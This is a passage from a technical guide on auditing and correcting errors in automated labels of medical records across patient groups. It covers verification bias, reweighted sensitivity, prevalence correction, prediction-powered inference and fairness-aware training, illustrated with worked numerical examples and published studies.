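The readers should not see the automated labels, because a reader who sees "negative" may skim the rest of a long note and agree. They should receive positive and negative records in random order so they can't guess the label from the order. Each reader should get records from every group. Otherwise, a strict reader who reviews most of the older patients' records can create an apparent difference between age groups.

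A pilot round shows where the definition is unclear. Guellil and colleagues had two doctors independently label the same 50 summaries, discuss every disagreement and revise the instructions. The doctors then labeled another 409 summaries for the test set. From the pilot to the test set, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on the detailed labels and from 0.85 to 0.92 on the simplest labels.

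Annotators usually agree less on labels that require more judgment. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two people label 300 notes from cancer patients for mentions of six topics, including jobs, housing and transport. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 on whether the text mentioned a topic, but 0.76 on whether it described a problem, such as unemployment. An auditor should report agreement for each patient group, since lower agreement in one group makes its error rates less certain.

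### Calculate the error rates

When reviewers choose records by the machine's label, verification bias can result: the sample contains too many positives, and a sensitivity calculated directly from it is usually far too high. In an example from Bhasin and colleagues, software labels 100 of 1,100 patients positive and the rest negative, and reviewers check 50 patients with each label.

| | Records reviewed | True cases found | Patients per reviewed record | Estimated true cases |
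|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled positive (100) | 50 | 49 | 2 | 98 |
| Labeled negative (1,000) | 50 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

The reviewers found 52 true cases, of which the software had labeled 49 positive, so its sensitivity seems to be 94.2%. But each reviewed negative represents 20 patients and each reviewed positive only two. After reweighting, the software found about 98 cases and missed about 60, for a sensitivity of 62.0%. The specificity changes from 97.9% to 99.8%. The true prevalence is 158 of 1,100, or 14.4%. (The paper prints 9.1%, which is the share labeled positive.)

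The same correction can be written as a formula, in which a is the share of the group that the machine labels positive:

sensitivity = PPV·a / [PPV·a + (1 − NPV)(1 − a)]

The sample gives valid estimates of PPV and NPV without correction, and the full dataset gives *a*, the share of positives. All three must be calculated separately for each group, because using the overall share for every group would give the wrong weights.

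Bhasin and colleagues' interval for the corrected sensitivity, 55% to 68%, is too narrow. The estimate of 60 missed cases is based on three cases among 50 records, and according to the published interval for the NPV, between 2% and 16% of the negative labels could be wrong. That would mean 21 to 162 missed cases and a sensitivity of 38% to 82%. If the reviewers had checked 300 negatives and found 18 cases, the sensitivity range would be about 51% to 72%. Once reviewers have checked a few dozen positives, reading more negatives is usually the better use of their time.

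Verification bias can also hide a gap in sensitivity between groups. Suppose younger and older patients each have 10,000 records and 200 true cases, and the labeler finds 90% of the cases in the younger group and 60% in the older. Reviewers check 200 records labeled positive and 200 labeled negative in each group.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled positive | 280 | 220 |
| True cases among them | 180 | 120 |
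| Labeled negative | 9,720 | 9,780 |
| True cases among them | 20 | 80 |
| Expected cases in 200 reviewed positives | 129 | 109 |
| Expected cases in 200 reviewed negatives | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity without reweighting | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 60% |

Without reweighting, a 30-point gap looks like about one point. Reweighting removes the bias but can't make up for the lack of data, since the comparison depends on whether the reviewers happen to find zero, one or two missed cases.

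One remedy is to look for missed cases where they are most likely to be. Suppose 400 of the older patients' negative records have a related billing code or a positive label from a second labeler, and these include 70 of the 80 missed cases. Reviewers can check all 400, along with all 220 positives, and then sample the other 9,380. If they read 200 of those and find no cases, up to about 1.5% of the 9,380, or roughly 140 patients, could still be cases. The sensitivity would then be between 36% and 63%. Reading 1,000 without finding a case would raise the lower limit to 55%. Billing codes and a second labeler can greatly reduce the reading, but reviewers still need a large sample of the remaining records to show that few cases are left.

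The correction hardly matters for common conditions. *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record* describes software that classified colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system and labeled about 45% of them normal. The PPV and NPV were both 97.0%, and the sensitivity was 96.3%, which matches the formula. The sensitivity would have been 97.0% with equal numbers of positives and negatives and no reweighting.

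*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) introduces a statistical method that makes group comparisons more precise by combining a few human-labeled records with many unlabeled ones. The method still needs human labels from the groups being compared.

### Compare the groups

A statistically insignificant difference does not show that a labeler works equally well for both groups. Suppose it finds 45 of 50 cases in one group and 40 of 50 in another. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 24. That interval includes zero, but it also includes gaps of more than 20 points.

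To show that two groups are similar enough, the researcher has to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit is five points and the labeler finds exactly 90% of the cases in both groups, this takes about 280 cases per group. At 2% prevalence, getting that many cases from a random sample would take about 14,000 records per group.

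Some gaps will also appear by chance when an audit covers many groups and conditions. The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, it would widen the interval in the example above to between −11 and 31 points.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes false alarms rarer but real gaps easier to miss, and in an audit a missed gap may do more harm. A reasonable compromise is to correct only for the two or three main comparisons and to check any other large gap in a new sample. When Preston and colleagues found an apparent gap for Pacific Islander patients based on 29 people, they checked it in a new sample and it nearly disappeared.

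There is no good statistical solution for very small groups. Merging them into an "other" category provides more cases but averages groups that may have little in common. A multilevel model keeps them separate but pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, most strongly for the smallest groups. This reduces extreme estimates caused by chance, but it also makes a real gap in a small group look smaller than it is. Reporting the raw counts next to each estimate shows readers how little data it is based on.

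### Decide whether the labels are fit for the planned use

Labels can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. In Sydney, Llama 3.3 labeled 123 patients as having injected drugs, and the human reader agreed on 122 of them. A hospital could use that list to offer help, though it would reach fewer of the older patients who need it. The labels would be a poor basis for comparing how common injecting is at different ages, because Llama 3.3 missed nearly half of the cases among older patients.

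A researcher comparing prevalence between two groups can use the audit to estimate how much the labels could distort the comparison. Suppose the study needs the ratio of prevalence to be right within 10%, and the labeler produces almost no false positives. The measured ratio is then roughly the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the labeler's sensitivities in the two groups. If the labeler finds 270 of 300 cases in one group and 264 of 300 in the other, the distortion is probably between −3% and +8%, so the labels are accurate enough. If it finds 27 of 30 and 26 of 30, the distortion could be anywhere from −14% to +25%, so the audit is too small to show whether the labels are accurate enough. The researcher can then read more records or adjust the results for the labeler's errors, which the next section covers.

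An audit's results apply only to the software, settings and type of records tested. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) used language models to infer voters' race from their names. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 mini correctly labeled 73% of a sample with equal numbers from each racial group. With reasoning set to high, it labeled 91% of the sample White and got only 33% of the labels right. A hospital that changes the model, the prompt or even one setting should repeat at least part of its audit.

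### Checks that need few or no human labels

Several cheaper checks can show where to look for errors, but each of them can miss errors that matter.

If two labelers often disagree about one patient group, at least one of them must be making many mistakes there. Agreement is much less informative, because different tools often fail on the same records. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared several tools that infer race from names. Three language models were right about 88% to 98% of the voters whom a neural network called pyethnicity labeled correctly, but only 11% to 21% of those it labeled incorrectly.

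When two labelers make the same errors, comparing them can make the group with the worse labels look better. Suppose both miss the same 30% of cases in one group, while in another group each independently misses 5%. They will disagree on none of the cases in the first group and about 10% in the second.

Reviewing disagreements takes little work and finds errors, but it can't measure how common they are. It misses cases where both sources make the same mistake, as the coders and the language model did with the US records of violent deaths. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well, and reweighting the two parts, fixes this.

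**Using a language model as the reviewer** has a similar weakness. An AI agent checking a patient's diagnosis usually has no outside source, so it would have to read the same notes as the labeler and could be misled by the same wording. Dasanaike, by contrast, had an agent search the web to check the race labels of 108 local officials. The agent found an outside source for 105 of them and discovered that four of the dataset's supposedly correct labels were wrong. Few researchers test whether such reviewers treat patient groups equally. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 36 included no test for bias, and only one tested for demographic bias.

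**Confident learning** looks for labels that contradict the predictions of a model trained on the rest of the data. The researcher splits the dataset into parts, usually five, and trains a model on four of them to predict the labels in the fifth, repeating this until every record has a prediction. The method flags a label as suspicious if the model confidently predicts a different one, meaning that the predicted probability of the other label is at least as high as its average among records that carry it.

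*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapted this method to outlines drawn on images and compared the share of suspicious pixels between groups. In the face images, the researchers made the outlines too small for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. The suspicious share for women was 3.1% with no corrupted outlines, 9.3% with a quarter of the women's outlines corrupted, and 15.0% with half corrupted. For men it stayed at about 3%. The method also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small rather than too large.

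When all of the women's outlines were corrupted, the signal weakened because the model had learned to associate women's faces with small outlines. A labeler that misses nearly every case in one group could escape detection for the same reason. The method can also raise false alarms. In a set of skin images, the suspicious share was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed anything, which could reflect worse outlines or harder images. They conclude that the results indicate possible label bias but do not measure the true error rate. A high suspicious share in one group is therefore a good reason to have people read more of its records.

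**Changing only the demographic words** in a note tests whether the labeler reacts to the patient's group itself. Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 add race or ethnicity and gender to invented sentences, changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower", for example, and then checked whether the labels for the six topics changed. They compared their own fine-tuned models with the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

| Share of sentence pairs with a changed label | Fine-tuned model | ChatGPT |
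|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a topic | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Mention of a problem | 9.9% | 18.2% |

ChatGPT changed its labels for any mention of a topic more often when the added gender was female than when it was male. No other difference between groups was significant for either model, but the samples were small, with 419 sentences for the first task and 253 for the second.

A changed label may have been wrong before or after the change, so these rates aren't error rates. They also don't show how much of the change was due to the demographic words, since any added word might change a label. Adding a neutral word, such as "tall", to the same sentences would provide a baseline.

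Later studies applied the same idea to other medical tasks. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) created 12 versions of each emergency department record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. This design can detect a change in a model's output that occurs for Black women, for example, but not for Black men or White women. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added six demographic descriptions to exam-style questions and found that the models changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Answering exam questions is harder than extracting a stated diagnosis, so the rate for labeling may well be lower.

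A labeler can pass this test and still have a large gap in error rates between groups. The test holds the rest of the note constant, but real notes about different groups can differ in length, wording and detail. Thompson and colleagues' opioid classifier relied on similar words for Black and White patients, yet it missed almost twice the share of cases among Black patients as among White patients.

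### When the group itself is recorded wrongly

An audit by group also requires knowing each patient's group. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the US primary care records of 5.86 million patients to their answers in Census Bureau surveys. The health records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients. The share was 17.7% for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Among patients with an entry in both sources, the entries differed for 8.0%.

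The smallest groups had the highest mismatch rates. According to the published counts, about 18% of the patients recorded as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander in the health records had the same entry in the Census data. Some of the rest may have reported more than one race to the Census, an option many practices' records don't seem to offer. Others may be Asian patients whose practice still used an older category that combined the two groups.

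Errors like these can hide a gap in labeling. Suppose a labeler finds 60% of the cases among patients who are Pacific Islanders according to the Census and 90% among everyone else. If the Census confirms only 18% of the patients recorded as Pacific Islanders, and the disease is equally common in both groups, the audit would show a sensitivity of about 85% for the recorded group, and the 30-point gap would look like a gap of about five points.

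They can also distort comparisons of disease. In the health records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Pacific Islander patients than among White patients, a difference that could be due to chance. When Ouyang and colleagues used the Census categories, the difference was 5.5 points. Part of the increase came from including White patients whose health records listed no race, only 7.1% of whom had diabetes.

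The Census data aren't a perfect reference either. Among people who answered two Census Bureau surveys at about the same time, 5.1% had different entries. One person often answers for the whole household, and people may describe themselves differently over time. An auditor with two sources can calculate error rates using each. Patients with a missing group should be reported separately, not dropped.

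**Inferring a patient's group from their name** fills in missing entries but adds errors. Pipal and colleagues tested this on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right for 89.3% of the voters it labeled, but it labeled only half of them, and for most of the rest it refused or answered "Unknown". It left 75% of Black voters and 18% of Hispanic voters without a label. Pyethnicity labeled everyone and was right for 78.5% of them, and for 94.1% of the half it was most confident about. Haiku's accuracy was therefore high largely because it skipped the harder names.

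The voters Haiku labeled "Unknown" tended to be older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger than average. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but with Haiku's labels the gap was about 10.3 years. In a medical audit, skipping patients in this way would remove many of the older Black patients, whose notes may be among the hardest to label.

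Assigning each person to the most likely group also tends to mix the groups, which shrinks the measured differences between them. Every tool that Pipal and colleagues tested understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration, by 36% to 65%. BIRDiE, a statistical method, instead uses each person's probability of belonging to each group. It came much closer, estimating a gap of 54.1 points when the true gap was 52.9.

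BIRDiE assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on a person's name once race and location are known. Dasanaike used a version that left location out of the outcome model, and it overstated the gaps in voter turnout and neighborhood income, which vary by location. A labeler's errors probably vary by location too, because notes are written differently at different hospitals, so an audit that left location out could be just as unreliable. Sending patients' names to a commercial model may also break the rules under which a hospital shares its data.

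**Privacy rules** can prevent an audit by group. Half of the patients in Guellil and colleagues' study were in their seventies and half were 80 or older, but the team couldn't compare the labeler's performance between the two groups. The organizations that controlled the data did not let the team link discharge summaries to individual patients, because this might have made the patients identifiable. The team plans to make these comparisons inside the secure system if it gets permission. Alternatively, the hospital's own staff could do the linking and release only the number of correct and incorrect labels in each group. Even those counts could identify someone in a small group, so the hospital might have to merge or withhold them.

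## Correcting results when labels are known to be wrong

Researchers who have measured a labeler's error rates can use them to correct an estimate, such as how common a disease is in each patient group, or to change how a model learns from the labels. These corrections work on averages, so they don't show which patients have the wrong label. They can also make a comparison between groups less accurate if researchers apply the same error rates to every group.

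### Correcting prevalence

The simplest correction solves the apparent-prevalence formula for the true prevalence. Statisticians call the result the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The labeler had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% in both groups, and prevalence based on its labels was 14% in Group A and 32% in Group B. The formula gives (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90, or 10%, for Group A and (0.32 − 0.05)/0.90, or 30%, for Group B, which are the true values.

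When error rates differ between groups, each group needs its own correction. Suppose a study has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and 20% of each group has a disease. The labeler has a specificity of 98% in both groups, but it finds 90% of the cases among younger patients and 60% among older ones. Its pooled sensitivity is therefore 75%.

| | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
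| Apparent prevalence | 19.6% | 13.6% | 6.0 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Corrected with the pooled error rates | 24.1% | 15.9% | 8.2 points |

The pooled correction gets the overall prevalence right but widens the false gap that the labeler's errors created between the groups. It divides the difference between the groups by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.73 here. This would be correct if the labeler were equally accurate in both groups, because its errors would then shrink a real gap.

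The accuracy of a corrected figure depends on the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose another hospital used Llama 3.3 as the Sydney team did, and the labels showed injecting drug use in 3.6% of patients aged 52 and over. With the Sydney sensitivity of 54%, the corrected figure is 6.7%. But the Sydney audit only narrowed that sensitivity to between 33% and 71%, so the true figure could be from 5% to 11%, even if the labeler works equally well at both hospitals.

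The formula can give a negative prevalence. This happens when the share of patients labeled positive is lower than the false positive rate, and it usually means that the error rates come from a different kind of sample.

### Hepatitis C and diagnosis codes

In *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) applied a correction by race at an urban US health center. Their labels were diagnosis codes in patients' records. Of 3,773 adults, 77 had a code for chronic hepatitis C, and chart review and follow-up tests confirmed the infection in 47 of them. To find out how often infected patients had no code, the team used a later period in which the center screened all adults. Of 341 tested patients without a code, five were infected.

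In this validation sample, the codes had a sensitivity of 74% for White patients and 93% for non-White patients. Before the correction, non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have a hepatitis C code. After the correction, they were 1.03 times as likely to have the infection, so nearly the whole gap seemed to come from errors in the codes. The team suggests that doctors may have checked non-White patients for hepatitis C more often.

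The method is called quantitative bias analysis. For each racial group, the researchers estimated the share of patients who were infected, both among those with a code and among those without one. They drew a plausible value for each share, used these values to simulate every patient's true infection status, and calculated the ratio between the groups. They repeated this 1,000 times, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.59 and 1.86.

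That range is too narrow, because Goldstein and colleagues enlarged the validation sample 100-fold for this demonstration. The real sample had too few patients in some categories. Dividing the published counts by 100 gives, among patients without a code, about two infections in 93 White patients and three in 242 non-White patients. The correction applies these rates to everyone without a code, so the two infected White patients account for about 25 of the 31 estimated infections among White patients. A simple recalculation from these counts gives a corrected ratio of about 1.1. If the tests had found only one infection among the 93 White patients, the ratio would be about 1.8, and the racial gap would look real.

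The published sensitivities are also too high, because of verification bias. The validation sample includes all 77 patients with a code but only 341 without one, although 3,696 patients in the main group had no code. For all patients together, reweighting lowers the sensitivity from 90% to about 46%. Putting the unweighted sensitivity and specificity (92%) into the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a prevalence of about −7%. The team's estimate of 2.6% avoids this problem because it uses the shares of patients with and without a code who were infected, which the sampling doesn't distort. But the team suggests that other researchers could reuse its sensitivity and specificity, which would be a mistake without reweighting.

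### Adding a correction from a random sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For the prevalence of a disease in one patient group, it works like this:

1. Run the labeler on every record in the group and calculate the share of positive labels.
2. Have people read a random sample of the same group's records.
3. For each record in the sample, subtract the machine's label from the human one. The result is +1 for a missed case, −1 for a false positive and 0 if the labels agree.
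4. Add the average of these differences to the share from step 1.

In symbols:

estimate = average machine label in all records + average (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose there are 10,000 older patients in the example above, and the labeler marks 13.6% of them positive. People read 400 of these patients' records, chosen at random, and find 80 cases. The labeler missed 32 of those cases and marked 6 healthy patients in the sample as sick, so it undercounted by (32 − 6)/400, or 6.5 percentage points. Adding this to 13.6% gives a corrected estimate of 20.1%.

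*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty of such an estimate. Here the 95% margin of error is about 3.0 points, compared with 3.9 points for the 400 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the labeler would take about 670 human labels.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the labeler's bias cancels out because its average label in a random sample is expected to equal its average label in the full data. The correction therefore works whatever causes the errors, including a tendency to miss faint disease. But the bias doesn't cancel if people read only the short or easy records. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the difference between human and machine labels varies from record to record.

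When the machine labels are very poor, the basic estimate can be less precise than one made from the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that prevents this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the machine labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a well-chosen weight it is at least as precise as the estimate from human labels alone. Researchers can also gain precision by keeping a language model's probability for each answer instead of only its top answer, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

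**A small group needs its own human labels.** If older patients make up 5% of a dataset, a random sample of 400 records includes about 20 of them, and a correction based on those 20 has a margin of error of about 13 points. The average difference between human and automated labels across all 400 records mostly reflects the younger patients. Using it to correct both groups would raise each estimate by only 0.7 points, from 13.6% to 14.3% for older patients, and leave the gap between the groups unchanged.

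The correction also saves the least human labeling in the group with the worst machine labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by about R² × 100%, where R² is the share of the variation in the human labels that the machine labels explain. In the example, R² is 0.79 for younger patients and 0.46 for older ones. Estimating prevalence to within 3 percentage points takes about 680 human labels per group without machine labels. With machine labels, it takes about 150 for younger patients and 370 for older ones.

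**Correcting a model's test score.** The same approach works for a downstream model's sensitivity, which is the share of patients who have the disease and are flagged, divided by the share who have the disease. Each share is an average, so a random sample can correct it. In Group A, 9.5% of patients were both labeled positive and flagged, and 14% were labeled positive, so a perfect model's apparent sensitivity was 68%. Suppose people read 200 random records and find 20 cases. The labeler caught 19 of them and wrongly labeled 9 other records positive. The model flagged the one case the labeler missed, which adds half a point to the 9.5%. The labeler marked 28 records positive when only 20 were cases, which takes 4 points off the 14%. Both shares become 10%, and the corrected sensitivity is 100%. This works even if the model has learned to repeat the labeler's mistakes, but each group needs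 enough true cases in its sample.

**Design-based supervised learning** extends the correction to regressions with several explanatory variables. It gives each record a new value:

corrected value = machine label + (human label − machine label) / chance of selection

Records that nobody read keep the machine label. In the example, each record had a 1 in 25 chance of selection, so each sampled record represents itself and 24 unread ones, and any correction to its label is multiplied by 25. A missed case in the sample gets a value of 0 + 25 × 1, or 25, and a false positive gets 1 − 25, or −24. These values make no sense for an individual patient, but the average value over all 10,000 records is again 20.1%.

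The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values. The errors in these values average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables, which is the condition Yang and Wang gave for unbiased results. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, note that the method works however biased the machine labels are. It requires only that every record has a known chance of selection that isn't too close to zero. The chance can differ between records, so a researcher can sample a small group more heavily.

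### Choosing which records people read

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a method for directing human labeling to where it should help most. The method uses an initial random sample to predict how far a language model's answers will be from the human ones in each group. It then collects more human labels in the groups with the largest predicted errors and reweights the results to account for the uneven sampling.

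They tested this on ratings of how polite or offensive a text is. The groups were made up of the people who gave the ratings, not the people described in the texts, so the results apply to patient groups only by analogy. GPT-5.2's predictions were least accurate for raters aged 50 and over. The table shows the average error of the corrected estimates, in percentage points, when 200 human labels were used in total.

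| | Random sampling | Sampling where the model errs most |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness, age 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, average of three age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, age 50 and over | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness, average of three age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Results improved slightly for the oldest group but worsened by more for the others. In the offensiveness test, the error for people under 35 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. The method also moved few labels, giving the oldest group about 12 politeness labels instead of 9. A researcher who already knows which groups matter can set a minimum number of human labels for each one.

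Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, choose individual records instead of groups for people to label. Their method selects the records whose human label is hardest to predict from everything known beforehand. To reach the same precision on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels, while the best competing method needed 1,100. Researchers can also check the result as labels come in and stop once it is precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

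In simulations by Gao and colleagues, simpler rules for choosing which records to read did not help. Choosing records where the language models' labels were uncertain worked about as well as choosing at random, and choosing those where the models gave different labels worked much worse. Gao and colleagues estimated one overall average, so their results don't show whether the method would make a comparison of groups more precise. As in design-based supervised learning, every record must have some chance of being selected, because the guarantee depends on random sampling, not on the quality of the language models.

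### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test of how labeling errors and these corrections affect research conclusions. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts and checked whether the machine labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels on each one.

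About 31% of conclusions were wrong for the best models, and half were wrong for the smallest. The study calls this "LLM hacking", although most of it was accidental. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference for 26% of the hypotheses where none existed. Where there was a real difference, the labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The overall error rate weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally. Conclusions drawn at random would have been wrong 62.5% of the time.

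A high F1 score did not guarantee correct conclusions: on one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Researchers can also choose among many combinations of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant result. Someone comparing patient groups should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing the results.

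The team then tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing some of the machine labels with human ones, without further correction, left false positive rates of 30% to 40%. The remaining machine labels still contain errors. In the example of the older patients, replacing 400 machine labels with human ones would raise the apparent prevalence only from 13.6% to 13.9%. Discarding the machine labels and using 100 human ones gave a false positive rate of about 10%.

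Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives to the intended level, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points because correction widens the margin of error. In the example with younger and older patients, 10,000 uncorrected machine labels per group give a false gap of 6 points with a margin of error of about 1 point, so the gap looks certain. If people read 100 records per group to correct it, the margin grows to about 7 points. The false gap is then no longer significant, but a real gap of 5 points would usually go undetected too.

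This trade-off doesn't justify skipping the correction, because the uncorrected analysis finds more real effects partly by treating every machine label as correct, which understates the uncertainty. But a researcher who corrects the labels with a small sample should expect many inconclusive results.

The 31% figure shouldn't be applied directly to medical labels. All the tasks come from social science, many involve judgments about ideology or tone, and the models are several generations old. Some disagreement is also unavoidable when a result is close to the significance threshold, because small changes in the data can change the conclusion.

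### Training on labels with known error rates

A model trained on labels that miss many cases in one group classifies too few of that group's patients as positive. Wang and colleagues, who tested fairness constraints on mislabeled census data, also describe a way to prevent this by changing the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. In the formulas below, L₊ is the usual penalty for a prediction if the patient is sick, and L₋ is the penalty if the patient is healthy. Se and Sp are the labeler's sensitivity and specificity in the patient's group.

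penalty for a positive label = [Sp·L₊ − (1 − Se)·L₋] / (Se + Sp − 1)

penalty for a negative label = [Se·L₋ − (1 − Sp)·L₊] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a group has 100 sick patients, and the labeler marks 60 of them positive and produces no false positives. Each wrong prediction should add 1 point to a model's penalty, so a model that misses all 100 patients should get 100 points. The ordinary loss gives it only 60, because 40 of its mistakes match the labels. The corrected loss adds 1/0.6 points, or about 1.67, for each missed patient with a positive label, which brings the total for all 60 to 100. A model that finds all 100 patients should get no penalty. The corrected loss adds 1 point for each of the 40 negative labels it contradicts and subtracts about 0.67 points for each of the 60 positive labels it matches, so the total is zero.

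Each group needs its own error rates here too. In the earlier example with label sensitivities of 90% and 60%, the model's cutoffs on true risk were 0.56 and 0.83 instead of 0.50. Correcting both groups' predictions with a pooled sensitivity of 75% would move the cutoffs to 0.42 and 0.63. The model would then call too many patients positive in the first group and still too few in the second.

**Forcing equal error rates can make a model worse.** Many fairness methods require a model to have the same sensitivity in every group, but they measure sensitivity against the available labels. Suppose 20% of two groups are sick, the labels in one group are correct, and 30% of the labels in the other are flipped at random. A perfect model's apparent sensitivity is 100% in the first group and 37% in the second, because most of the positive labels there belong to healthy people. The model can raise the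 second figure only by flagging healthy people. If it flags everyone, its apparent sensitivity is 100% in both groups, which meets the requirement.

Wang and colleagues prove that if two groups differ only in such random flips, the requirement produces a model whose sensitivity equals its false alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. Their census experiment came close to this. The requirement raised the false alarm rate from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men.

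Their solution corrects the loss and also applies the fairness requirement to an estimate of the true error rates. They tested it by adding different error rates to each group's training labels in datasets on income, arrests, credit and law students. The table shows three of the results, with accuracy in brackets. The gap is the largest difference between groups in sensitivity or false alarm rate, measured on the original test labels. All the models had to meet the fairness requirement during training.

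| Dataset | No correction | Corrected with the true error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8.4 points (76.1%) | 1.5 points (81.2%) | 1.4 points (76.0%) |
| Arrests, four groups | 12.9 points (53.7%) | 0.9 points (65.7%) | 2.5 points (58.8%) |
| Credit | 2.7 points (70.5%) | 11.8 points (68.5%) | 11.1 points (71.5%) |

The correction greatly reduced the gap in the first two datasets but made it much larger in the credit data, which has only 1,000 records. Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared when the team estimated the error rates with confident learning, without any human labels. The correction can also do harm when no errors have been added to the labels. On the income data, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

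None of these datasets is medical, and the errors were random within each group and class, as the method assumes. The correction adds the same weight to every positive label. If a labeler mostly misses faint disease, nearly all of those labels belong to patients with clear signs, so the model still has almost no examples of faint disease to learn from.

### Repairing the labels automatically

Some methods try to find and correct the wrong labels. A typical one trains several models on the existing labels, finds records where most of the models' predictions contradict the label, and flips the labels that are contradicted most strongly. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested this method and five others on nine standard datasets, mostly non-medical, after mislabeling records in one or both groups.

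A high share of correct labels is a poor guide to whether a repair has made a dataset fairer. The method that restored the most original labels produced models that were hardly fairer than those trained on the unrepaired data, possibly because models trained on biased labels learn the bias and so detect scattered mistakes but miss systematic ones. Another method, which gave similar records the same label, kept the gaps between groups small, but its models were less accurate. A third method offered the best compromise between accuracy and small gaps.

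Automatic repair is especially risky for rare conditions. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) tested the same flipping method on bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent. The method changed about 27% of all labels and relabelled more than 90% of the true fraud cases as non-fraud. The models had seen so little fraud that they treated correct fraud labels as mistakes. In a medical dataset, the method could remove the correct labels for a rare disease in the same way.

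The team's own version flips a label only if this brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. It did much better, but it sometimes balanced the groups by adding errors. In one test, the researchers turned 20% of the negative labels positive among applicants aged 50 and over. This left about 90% of all labels correct. The method raised that to 92%, but it also turned about 4% of the negative labels positive among younger applicants, whose labels had all been correct.

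Equal shares were a reasonable goal in that experiment because the researchers had shuffled the applicants' ages, so fraud was equally common in both groups. A disease is often more common in some patient groups than in others. In Sydney, 27% of the younger patients and 7% of the older ones had injected drugs, so a method that aimed for equal shares would have erased a real difference.

### Relabeling with better software or human readers

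Relabeling replaces individual labels, so it can help with tasks that correcting averages can't. For example, a hospital may need to know which patients to contact, and training an image model to recognize faint disease requires correctly labeled examples of it.

Relabeling the whole dataset with a better labeler is inexpensive. Radiologists agreed with GPT-5.4 in about three-quarters of the disagreements they reviewed for Yamagishi, so accepting all of its changes would fix about three labels for every correct one it made wrong. But researchers also have to audit the new labels by patient group.

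Researchers can also use human labels to train the labeler. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) studies how to divide a small set of human labels between training a language model and correcting its remaining errors. Each labeled record is used for only one purpose, because a model usually makes fewer errors on the records it was trained on, and reusing them for the correction would make the labeler seem more accurate than it is.

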